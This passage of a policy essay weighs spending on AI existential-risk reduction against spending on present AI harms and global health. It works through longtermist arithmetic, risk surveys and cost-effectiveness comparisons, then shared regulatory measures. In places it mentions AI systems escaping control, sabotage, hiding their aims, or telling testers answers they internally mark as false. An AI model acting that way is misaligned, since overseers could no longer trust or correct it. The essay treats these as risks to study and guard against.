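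The appeal to authenticity is also a better reason to discount distant people's happiness than their misery. We can see why they should not live under a cruel dictatorship without understanding their music. Riedener himself thinks governments should spend much more on the future. He thinks the United States should both invest in AI safety and help Ukraine, even if helping Ukraine does less expected good. His argument concerns people ten thousand or more years away, and he counts people of the next couple of centuries as contemporaries, so it gives little reason to neglect anyone in 2150.

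Jecker and colleagues describe ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African ethic that emphasises solidarity, as a "family first" ethic that permits some partiality towards present people. In ubuntu, belonging to the group gives each member a supreme value, so it may be wrong to impose sacrifices on one person to help many. They also report that African philosophers tend to see past, present and future generations as one community. Ubuntu can therefore forbid sacrificing the poor and still require people to protect their descendants. Jecker and colleagues offer it as an illustration and don't work out how it would divide a budget.

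Partiality can also harm the people critics want to protect. A rich American who puts her own circle first will mostly help other rich Americans. If weak ties excuse her from helping people in 2300, they may also excuse her from helping infants in Burkina Faso. Those infants depend on the same impartial concern for strangers that supports the longtermist argument.

### Equals later, but not yet

Floris tries to give present people priority without appealing to personal ties. He argues that people in the distant future already have rights, but weaker ones than people alive now have.

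Floris imagines a choice between limiting climate damage two thousand years from now and spending the same resources on trivial benefits for the present generation. He argues that choosing the trivial benefits wrongs future people even if a later generation prevents the damage, because those who made the choice ignored claims they should have considered. Future people can have such claims before they exist, in his view, because they are "expected persons", meaning people who will probably exist. He compares them with the dead, whose wishes can still bind the living.

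The argument for unequal rights starts from the premise that being expected to become a person matters only because being a person matters. When one thing matters only for the sake of another, the second is worth more. For example, educating poor children is worth more than the opportunity to educate them. People who already exist therefore have a higher moral status than people who are only expected to exist. This inequality is temporary, because future people will have full status once they are alive.

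Status and the seriousness of what each side stands to lose both count, so severe climate damage outweighs trivial benefits. Floris then changes the example so that the resources would feed people who have long lacked adequate food. He argues that the hungry should come first if the two interests are equally serious. He concludes that the long-term future is a key moral priority but not the overriding one.

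The second half of his theory is less convincing than the first. "Expected" describes what people today know about those who will live later, and climate damage will harm them when they are full persons, so it is not obvious why their status on the day of the decision should weaken their claims. Floris also doesn't say what should happen when the future victims outnumber the hungry by a million to one. If the victims' claims can be added together, a somewhat lower status makes little difference to the total, so he also needs some limit on adding claims to defeat strong longtermism.

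### When high risk makes the future worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that making the present century safer is not necessarily more valuable if the century is more dangerous. He reaches this counterintuitive conclusion without rejecting the longtermists' moral assumptions.

Suppose each century of human life is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

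v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent, but nearly a thousand centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which together make v/r. The project therefore gains:

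(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The level of risk cancels out, because a higher risk gives the project more danger to remove but shortens the future that the project protects in the same proportion. Halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value, whether that risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Even removing it entirely gains only v, the value of one century.

Bostrom's project removes a fixed amount of risk, 10⁻⁸, so its value is 10⁻⁸ × v/r, which falls as the risk rises. With 10 billion lives a century, Thorstad's model gives these results:

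| Risk in every century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Lives gained by a 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | 500 |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 trillion (10¹⁴) | 1 million |
| 0.0001% | 10,000 trillion (10¹⁶) | 100 million |

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives requires, at this population, a risk of about one in a million per century. Someone who puts this century's risk at 20 per cent can reach such numbers only by believing that the risk will soon fall steeply. Thorstad calls this belief the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan.

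He compares two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of death. One faces it only for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she has good reason to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does today, so he would do better to enjoy the time he has.

The same reasoning applies to humanity. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for ever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent after two centuries, the same cut is worth 16 centuries, and if it falls to 0.01 per cent, the cut is worth 160. If the high risk lasts 50 centuries instead, the value drops back to a tenth of a century, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive that long anyway.

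Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so soon or so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but the model ties danger to how much people consume, while the dangers from AI and engineered viruses come mainly from new technology. Governments also tend to underspend on safety that benefits the whole world.

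Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. This possibility is the most relevant one here, and it is alarming for anyone who fears unaccountable power. Because Thorstad does not address it, his result is a serious challenge to people who believe both that existential risk is high now and that the future has astronomical value, but it does not settle whether they can answer that challenge.

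It doesn't put bednets first either. If $1 billion removed 1 per cent of this century's total risk, it would gain 1 per cent of a century, or 100 million lives. That is 10 lives per $100, still 400 times as many as the nets save. Without the astronomical numbers, the comparison depends mostly on how much risk a given sum can remove, and there is very little evidence on that.

### Could the arithmetic justify sacrificing people?

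Bostrom's calculation strengthens Jecker and colleagues' warning about sacrificing living people for a distant goal. Taken literally, it implies that a government could let a million poor people die to cut existential risk by 10⁻⁸, because it would gain 100 expected lives for each one lost.

Greaves and MacAskill do not draw that conclusion. They say people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral constraint forbids it. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, an online essay, calls this "an extremely modest principle". The principle may require a donor to choose AI research over bednets, but it does not allow an official to have people killed. Their main comparison also covers only projects that do no net harm in the near future. This condition protects people less than a right would, because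 a project can ruin a few lives and still pass if it benefits enough others.

The protection offered by the exception for moral constraints depends on how firm rights are. If rights are absolute, no expected benefit can override them. But many people who believe in rights would let a government violate one person's rights to save a million people. If they also accept Bostrom's sum, a project with only a faint connection to extinction could count as saving that many. They can avoid this conclusion by refusing to let speculative chances override a right. An official would then have to show that a disaster was likely and that nothing milder would prevent it. Mogensen goes further and rejects the idea that moral constraints and personal freedoms become insignificant when the stakes are high enough.

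A rule of this kind would matter most to marginalised people, who are the least able to take an official to court. But rights settle fewer disputes about money, because they determine who should get it only when it is already owed to someone. The Dutch tax authority owed compensation to the families it wrongly accused, and it could not have paid that debt by funding alignment research, however many future lives the research might save. By contrast, neither applicant has a right to the trustee's £1 million, so she may give it to the lawyers or to the researchers without wronging the other.

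## Does the case for reducing existential risk depend on future people?

Coxon fears that AI will kill everyone by 2030. If he is right, nearly all the victims are alive now, including the trustee with £1 million, the lawyers who have applied for it and the families they defend. If the catastrophe came in 2150, almost nobody alive today would live to see it, and someone who gave no weight to unborn people would have little reason to pay to prevent it. With an early date, the conflict is between the certain harm AI is doing to some living people and the risk that it might kill all of them.

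Preventing a catastrophe at a date in between would benefit both people alive today and people not yet born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate that if the United States escaped a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. The share is lower for later dates, though a child who is five today will be only 54 in 2075.

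### How likely do people think it is?

The newest figures come from people who already fear the danger. The others are a few years old.

| Who | Estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders and thinkers in work on existential risk, February 2026 | Median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers from 5% to 95% | Judgement of people who chose this work |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% for extinction within ten years | Judgement of a researcher at Anthropic |
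| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century | A 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, times a 20% chance that it ends in catastrophe |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median of 5% for extinction or something similar | Survey of people who publish on AI |
| Forecasting tournament | About 3% for extinction this century | Participants' forecasts |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing. "Disempowerment" means that people permanently lose control of their future, though they might survive. One of the 59 put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The 25 per cent figure therefore cannot be used directly to estimate deaths.

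The 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed its question about extinction. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they used four different wordings, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. This makes it unlikely that one loaded phrase produced the result. It doesn't show that the researchers know the answer, because they could all be guessing.

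O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities, because the question treats them as if they could see the future and hides how unsure they are. In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 per cent of the answers named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. But a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance may still worry most about fake news, which she sees every day, so the two surveys can both be right. The harms of marginalised groups were not near the top either, with bias the main worry in 4.5 per cent of answers and inequality in 3.8 per cent.

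Sceptics seldom estimate the probability of extinction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote after the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, called extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely". They point out that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only after someone had automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to intervene.

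This is a good reason to expect some warning, but a weaker reason to expect that catastrophe will be averted, because a company or government that notices the warning also has to stop, and its rivals may not. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed or misused AI could kill millions of people without being superintelligent.

### The sum without future people

About 8.2 billion people are alive. Suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction within their lifetimes by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. The number of deaths it averts, on average, is:

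8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

The project will almost certainly avert no deaths, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting them all. If it costs $1 billion, each expected death averted costs about $1,220.

Saving a life through the best charities in poor countries costs more than that. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at $4,500 for a programme in northern Nigeria that pays caregivers to bring infants for vaccination. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million that year and expects the money to save about 86,000 lives. That works out to about $5,000 per life, which is a little too high because some of the grants had aims other than preventing deaths.

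At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To do equally well, the AI project has to lower the risk by:

200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.000024, or 0.0024 percentage points

The charity's cost per life saved would not stay the same across a billion dollars of spending. GiveWell (2021) estimated that in March 2020 malaria medicine cost $2,000 per life saved in Burkina Faso and $8,000 in Chad. GiveWell funds the cheapest opportunities first, so it expects the cost per life to rise as it gives more. At $8,000 a life, a cut in risk of 0.0015 percentage points would be enough. Each additional dollar for AI safety probably achieves less too, so rising costs don't clearly favour either side.

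### When the worst off count for more

Prioritarians will give more weight to saving the Nigerian infants, because they are among the worst-off people in the world, whereas extinction would also kill the rich. If a benefit to the worst off counts three times as much, the charity's 200,000 lives count as 600,000, and the AI project has to lower the risk by about 0.0073 percentage points to match them.

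That figure slightly understates the case for the AI project, because extinction would kill the worst off too. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites an estimate that 712 million people live in extreme poverty. If their deaths also count three times, extinction is as bad as 9.6 billion ordinary deaths, and the break-even cut falls to 0.0062 points. If a project lowered the risk by 0.01 points, the worst off would have to count nearly six times as much as everyone else for the charity to do more good.

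Whether a risk reduction of 0.0024 or 0.0073 percentage points is a demanding requirement depends on how large the risk is to begin with. The table leaves out the adjustment for poor people who would die in an extinction.

| Chance of extinction | Share of that risk $1 billion must remove | Share if the worst off count three times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024% | 0.073% |
| 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
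| 0.01% | 24% | 73% |
| 0.001% | Impossible | Impossible |

At Hubinger's 10 per cent, $1 billion would need to remove only about one part in 4,100 of the danger to do as much good as the charity. At 0.001 per cent, the charity does more good even if $1 billion would eliminate the danger. The choice therefore depends heavily on what Richards and colleagues mean by "extremely unlikely". If they mean less than one in 41,000, someone who cares only about living people should give the money to the charity in Nigeria, but if they mean one in 100, the question is still open.

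Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume that the risk from AI is 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion would remove one hundredth of it. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, AI work saves 4,000 times as many expected lives per dollar as malaria nets. If only people alive today count, the same $1 billion averts 82,000 expected deaths at about $12,200 each, and malaria nets save more lives per dollar. But if the risk is 3 per cent and the money still removes one hundredth of it, the price falls to about $400 per death averted, and AI work is far more cost-effective than nets. People who think the risk is small therefore need to count future generations to justify putting AI first, while those who think it is large and near may not.

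### Nobody has measured the effect

All of these comparisons depend on how much risk a given sum of money removes, and nobody has measured that. Researchers can test a vaccine by comparing death rates among children who receive it and children who don't. They can't test alignment research this way, because there is only one Earth. If humanity reaches 2040 unharmed, they will not be able to tell whether the research prevented a catastrophe or there was never any danger.

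Safety spending could even increase the risk. One of the 59 people surveyed in February 2026 remarked that most AI safety fellowships serve as internship programmes for the AI companies. The respondent didn't object to this, but wanted the field to do more besides. If safety money trains staff for those companies, however, some of it may help them build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose a $1 billion project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.002 points, at about $6,100 per expected death averted, which makes it less cost-effective than the charity.

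Estimates for charities can be badly wrong too. GiveWell (2017) reports that in 2011 its staff checked a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of treating children for worms and found that errors had made it wrong by a factor of about 100. The charity's price is only about four times the AI project's $1,220, so a much smaller error would reverse the comparison. GiveWell could at least find the errors, because researchers had data on worms.

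### What a government would pay

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American officials already apply to road safety and pollution.

The method puts a price on small changes in risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. This was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, with a range that started at about $7 million. The argument then runs:

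1. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in it.
2. For less than $400 billion, the US government could pay for ten years of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. These would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. The measures would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
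4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Officials count later benefits for less. Even if every benefit arrived after ten years, at a discount of 7 per cent a year, the lives would be worth $646 billion.
6. The share that goes to Americans alive in 2025 is worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious, but step 2 is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours. They think the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. Imagining these worlds makes the claim easier to picture but provides no evidence for it.

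Shulman and Thornley have better evidence for pandemics. Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. AI has no such record. Shulman and Thornley also allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, out of roughly $320 billion of itemised costs, so a government could accept their whole argument and spend nearly all the money on disease.

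The argument also doesn't show that these measures should come before help for the poorest. An American life is worth $7 million in this method because Americans can afford to pay a lot for safety. Worldwide, cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points averts 5 million expected deaths, at up to $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would lower the cost to $16,000, still about three times GiveWell's figure. The $10 billion for AI might do better by itself. It would match GiveWell's figure if it lowered the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.04 points, but Shulman and Thornley give no separate estimate for AI.

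Shulman and Thornley's method does protect poor citizens from one danger, which is that a government following strong longtermism might raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. They think voters would reject this, and they want longtermists to commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics instead. Under that approach, people would pay little more than their own safety is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley believe it would reduce existential risk almost as much as strong longtermism would.

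### Going extinct and being extinct

Émile Torres, whose attacks on longtermism led some readers to think that its critics do not care about extinction, distinguishes two senses of the word. Going Extinct is the process in which people die, and Being Extinct is the condition afterwards, in which nobody exists and nobody will have descendants. The distinction is like the one between dying and being dead, since someone can dread a painful death without minding that she will no longer exist.

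Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be terrible if it involved suffering and early death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction would be bad. On further-loss views, Being Extinct would also be bad, because the universe would then lack happy lives, art, science or moral agency.

The difference is clearest in a peaceful extinction. Suppose an AI system persuades everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view would see nothing bad in this extinction, as long as nobody is coerced. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

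Torres leans towards the equivalence view and doubts that AI will kill everyone, but still thinks there may be very strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe. It would kill more than 8 billion people. If they knew what was coming, they would also suffer in a way that the victims of other disasters don't, because they couldn't comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world. So a critic of longtermism can take extinction very seriously for the sake of people alive now.

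The two views lead to different spending. On an equivalence view, a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be almost as bad as one that killed everybody. Lowering the chance of the first by 0.01 percentage points averts 812,000 expected deaths, and the same reduction for the second averts 820,000. Derek Parfit thought the deaths of the last 1 per cent would make a far greater difference than the deaths of the other 99 per cent, because they would end the human future.

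An underground refuge could let 1,000 people survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Parfit might consider it immensely valuable, but it would save only 1,000 of the people alive now, and only if the catastrophe happened. Shulman and Thornley accept that refuges do little for the present generation, and think governments should build them only if citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. Someone who cares mainly about living people, especially those with the least protection, would rather prevent the catastrophe or limit how many it kills.

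Writers also disagree about who counts as human. Torres points out that an AI system that killed us all might itself count as humanity under Bostrom's definition, which covers any intelligent life that originated on Earth. On the equivalence view, it makes no difference what replaces the people who died.

### Known harms against speculative ones

Richards and colleagues compare fear of AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however small the chance that hell exists, because hell would be infinitely bad. By the same reasoning, if extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every other problem. They say people do not set priorities this way in real life and give the example of asteroids, on which the world spends relatively little because a large strike is so unlikely.

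That is a fair criticism of some longtermist arguments, but 8.2 billion deaths is a finite number. So in the table above, reducing a small enough risk ranks below funding the charity, just as work on asteroids ranks below clean energy in their example.

Their other, stronger point is that work should start with harms we know AI can cause, because researchers have documented them and proposed remedies. The welfare agency's software has already accused the family, while extinction may never happen. But the trustee is paying to reduce the harm, and whether the money will do so can be uncertain even when the harm is certain. The lawyers may lose the case, or win it and see the agency buy equally bad software the next year. Certainty about the harm is a good reason to prefer present work only if people also have a fair idea of how to reduce it. They more often have one for present harms, and they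 can find out sooner when they have failed.

Many people also feel more obliged to help someone they can identify than to save one unknown person among millions. Rescuers will spend enormous sums to save trapped miners, even when spending the same money on safer mines would have saved more lives. The trustee knows the lawyers' clients by name, whereas nobody knows whom AI safety research might save, if it saves anyone.

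This feeling has some moral basis. The family faces near-certain ruin, and refusing them means telling particular people that they must bear it. But following it as a general rule would serve marginalised people badly. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software turned her down, and so never contact a lawyer. Identifiable victims tend to be those with a journalist, a charity or a confident relative on their side. GiveWell's programmes would also lose out, since nobody knows which children they save.

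A more careful version of the objection compares what each person stands to gain. Vaccinating an infant through the Nigerian programme costs about $146, according to GiveWell. At $4,500 per life saved, the programme saves roughly one life for every 31 infants vaccinated, which lowers each infant's risk of death by about 3.2 percentage points. A $1 billion AI project that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points gives each person in the world about 1/320 of that benefit. If the person with the most to gain has the strongest complaint, and weaker complaints can't be added together to outweigh it, the money should go to the vaccines, even though the AI project would avert about four times as many expected deaths.

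A measure that reduced the risk enough would reverse that verdict. If Hubinger is right about the risk, and a law or treaty could cut it from 10 to 5 per cent, everyone's chance of dying would fall by 5 percentage points, which is more than the vaccines achieve for the infant in northern Nigeria.

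## Which measures serve both aims, and where do they conflict?

A law or treaty that lowered everyone's risk of dying from AI might or might not also help the family wrongly accused by the welfare agency's software, depending on what the law requires. Six measures often appear in proposals from both sides, but they would have to do different things to serve each aim.

| Measure | What it must do for marginalised groups | What it must do about existential risk |
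|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compare error rates by race, sex, disability and income | Test for dangerous abilities and deception |
| Incident reporting | Record wrongful rejections, arrests and accusations | Record escapes, sabotage and near misses |
| Legal liability | Let victims sue at a cost they can afford | Make companies careful before a disaster |
| Interpretability research | Find out whether a system relies on race or a stand-in for it | Find out whether a model is hiding its aims |
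| Limits on military use | Prevent hurried or mistaken strikes on civilians | Keep AI away from decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Slower development | Hold back systems until someone has tested them on the people they affect | Hold back more capable models until people can control them |

### What each measure would change

An independent auditor has no stake in selling an AI system and can look for faults that its maker missed or ignored. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) describes such work by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions. It examined chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland and found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise regional candidates. A voluntary European Union code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for the makers of the most powerful models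 to let outside evaluators test them for severe dangers, including loss of control. An auditor doing one of these jobs would probably miss the faults the other looks for, but both need the same legal powers to see a company's records, test its system and publish the results.

Incident reports reveal patterns that nobody can see in a single case. For example, 50 wrongful accusations of fraud from the same software suggest a fault, while one looks like a clerical error. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so software that pushed thousands of families into poverty would not normally count. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents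 more broadly, to include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to test their products. In September 2025 two US senators, the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a bill that would let people sue the developers of defective AI systems much as they can sue the makers of other defective products. The bill would suit Gebru, who wants companies to answer in court, but a rejected job applicant can only sue if she knows that software rejected her and can find a lawyer. Liability does even less to prevent extinction. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, however much harm its product does, and if everyone died there would be no court to hear a claim. Liability can reduce existential risk only by making companies more careful about the smaller accidents that might come first.

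Interpretability is the clearest case of a technique that serves both aims. A researcher who can trace how a model reaches its decisions might discover that a hiring tool uses an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for race, or that a chatbot gives its testers answers it has internally marked as false. Roytburg and Miller recommend using safety researchers' methods for the audits that ethics researchers want. AI Forge, the American programme that funds university work on interpretability, could therefore serve both aims. However, the research does not oblige anyone to act on its findings, and an employer can still refuse to let outsiders examine its software.

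Limits on military use have the longest record of cooperation. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, report that activists, lawyers and institutions concerned with both kinds of risk, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together on this for years. Even Richards and colleagues, who think extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, expect everyone to agree that autonomous systems should be kept out of the nuclear chain of command. In 2026, Turner campaigned against Google's Pentagon deal and demanded wider limits, covering autonomous weapons and surveillance.

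A ban on weapons that act without human approval would probably not have saved the school in Minab, because military planners had a list of targets and too little time to check it. To protect those children, a rule would have had to specify how much checking a target needs. Such a rule would do little about nuclear command, which would need a separate rule that does nothing for people under conventional bombing.

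Demands to slow AI development have become more radical since the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to control advanced AI, argued for an international ban on research towards superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (September 2025). His ban would give governments time, but welfare agencies could keep using the software they already have.

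### Who pays for a delay?

Slower development could cost lives, and many of them would be poor people's. Suppose advanced AI would lead to a malaria treatment that saves 300,000 lives a year, nearly all of them in poor countries. A pause that delayed the treatment by one year would cost 300,000 lives. Counting only people alive today, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by this much to save as many:

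300,000 ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.000037, or 0.0037 percentage points

If the risk is 10 per cent, which Hubinger thinks is the minimum, the pause has to remove about 0.037 per cent of that risk, but if the risk is 0.01 per cent, the pause has to remove 37 per cent of it. A prioritarian who gives the malaria deaths triple weight would require roughly three times the reduction. If one country paused while its rivals carried on, the risk might not fall at all.

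The harm also depends on which work stops. A ban on systems that outperform people at everything could still let researchers build specialised drug-discovery tools, and the treatment might then arrive on time. If the drug research needed the banned systems, the harm would be just as great.

Many people die for lack of treatments that already exist, so inventing new ones is not the only way to save lives. At GiveWell's estimate of about $5,000 per life saved, $1.5 billion would save 300,000 people. Governments that wanted a one-year pause could therefore pay for vaccines and malaria nets to try to save as many lives as the pause would lose, though we can't assume they would. The cost per life would also rise as they used up the cheapest opportunities.

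A delay in AI development would help some poor people, such as call-centre workers in the Philippines, who would have longer to find other work before chatbots replaced them. Whether or not he gained from it, a smallholder in Malawi would have no more say over a delay than over the race to build superintelligence. Anyone who objects to companies imposing a risk on him without asking should also object to rich countries imposing a delay on him that way.

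### Open models and closed ones

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download, run and alter the model. A clinic in Nairobi could use it without sending patients' records abroad, and a researcher could check it for racial bias without asking permission. But an extremist could also remove the safeguards and ask for help with a pathogen. The company could not then cut off access, as it could with a closed model, because other people would already have copies of the weights.

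Richards and colleagues warn that limits on open release may make sense against a rogue AI but get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Bristow and colleagues report a related complaint that burdensome rules protect large companies from competition. If only three companies may run the most capable models, those companies decide who gets access and on what terms. Critics of unaccountable power have good reason to fear that outcome, and so does anyone who thinks AI could help make a dictatorship permanent.

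Openness can also harm marginalised people. An image model that anyone can alter helps the abusive partner in Harris's speech, who threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes. The dispute therefore divides both camps, and a blanket rule for or against openness serves both aims badly. A more promising rule would restrict only models that tests show to be dangerous. It would need a regulator that could resist pressure from companies that want their competitors' models declared dangerous.

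For models that stay closed, Bristow and colleagues mention an open letter asking for a "safe harbour" for independent evaluators, in which a company promises not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith. This would help researchers looking for discrimination as much as those looking for deception, though neither group could examine the weights.

### Secrecy and scarce auditors

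Some secrecy is justified. If a company discovers which questions get a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious, publishing those questions would help an attacker. But a company can use the same argument to hide how often its model misdiagnoses Black patients, and those error rates would not help anyone design a virus. A law could require companies to show that each detail they withhold would help an attacker, and to publish everything else.

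Auditors with security clearance could examine the secret part, but they would tend to look for what their employer cares about. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has dropped bias from its remit, so it has little reason to look for it. People who have suffered discrimination would also have to trust the auditors' report without being able to read it or choose who wrote it.

Even a fully open system runs short of auditors. Suppose a country has 20 auditors who each work 200 days a year, or 4,000 days in all. Testing a frontier model takes 500 of those days, and checking one agency's welfare software takes 50, so each additional frontier test would mean ten fewer welfare checks. In practice fewer checks would be lost, because a biologist who tests for knowledge of pathogens could not easily replace a lawyer who knows benefit rules. Competition would be greatest for people who understand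 the inner workings of models, since both jobs need them.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers face tighter resources. As a small example, Richards and colleagues say that researchers who have to fill in questionnaires about how their work might affect existential risk may have less time to ask whether their models reinforce social bias. They also claim that prioritising existential risk can weaken work on known harms, but not the reverse. That is hard to accept, because an auditor who spends a day on welfare software has one less day to test AI models for deception. Training more auditors would ease the conflict, but not before the next few models come out.

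### Four proposals for cooperation

Researchers have tried to reconcile the two sides since before ChatGPT existed. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) describes seeing the two sets of issues as entirely disconnected as a mistake. Later proposals differ mainly in what they require people to agree on.

Stix and Maas ask for agreement on policy alone. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people who will never share a philosophy settle on a rule because they need one soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. For AI they suggest four subjects: the publication of research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities manipulate what people see and think. Someone worried about companies that profit from surveillance and someone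 worried about a regime that could make its values permanent can support the same restrictions on this last technology.

Stix and Maas support their proposal with history. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, Stix and Maas suggest, missed a chance to influence policy. These two cases and a third, a 1975 conference on genetic engineering, cannot prove that unity works, and their own list of drawbacks is persuasive. An agreement of this kind can collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. At worst, it produces a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", that doesn't require its signatories to do anything.

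Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, ask for agreement on a method like the one companies already use, which places each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. They tentatively put human extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Under this method, effort should be proportionate to risk, and plans for different risks should fit together. A chemical company can prevent spills this year while it prepares for the end of its carbon-intensive business. A company can also recognise a risk and decide to tolerate it for now.

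The grid makes it harder to pretend that one risk cancels another, but it gives no method for dividing £1 million. It also measures impact on society as a whole, so the ruin of one family hardly counts. Sætra and Danaher concede that some people regard putting numbers on risks as a political act, and doubt that the fiercest critics would fill in a grid.

Neither proposal ended the dispute. Bristow and colleagues list a few joint efforts, including an open letter asking for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. The Act now does, though many others lobbied over it too. The late 2025 survey by Saeri and colleagues rated discrimination and loss of control on the same scales, much as Sætra and Danaher had recommended. But Roytburg and Miller still found the two research fields largely separate in 2025, and the September 2026 quarrel repeated much of the 2023 one.

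*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes a broader definition of AI safety. It argues that treating safety as mainly about extinction may exclude researchers who come to the field from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt forecasts of extinction against safety measures in general. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail. Very few discussed extinction directly.

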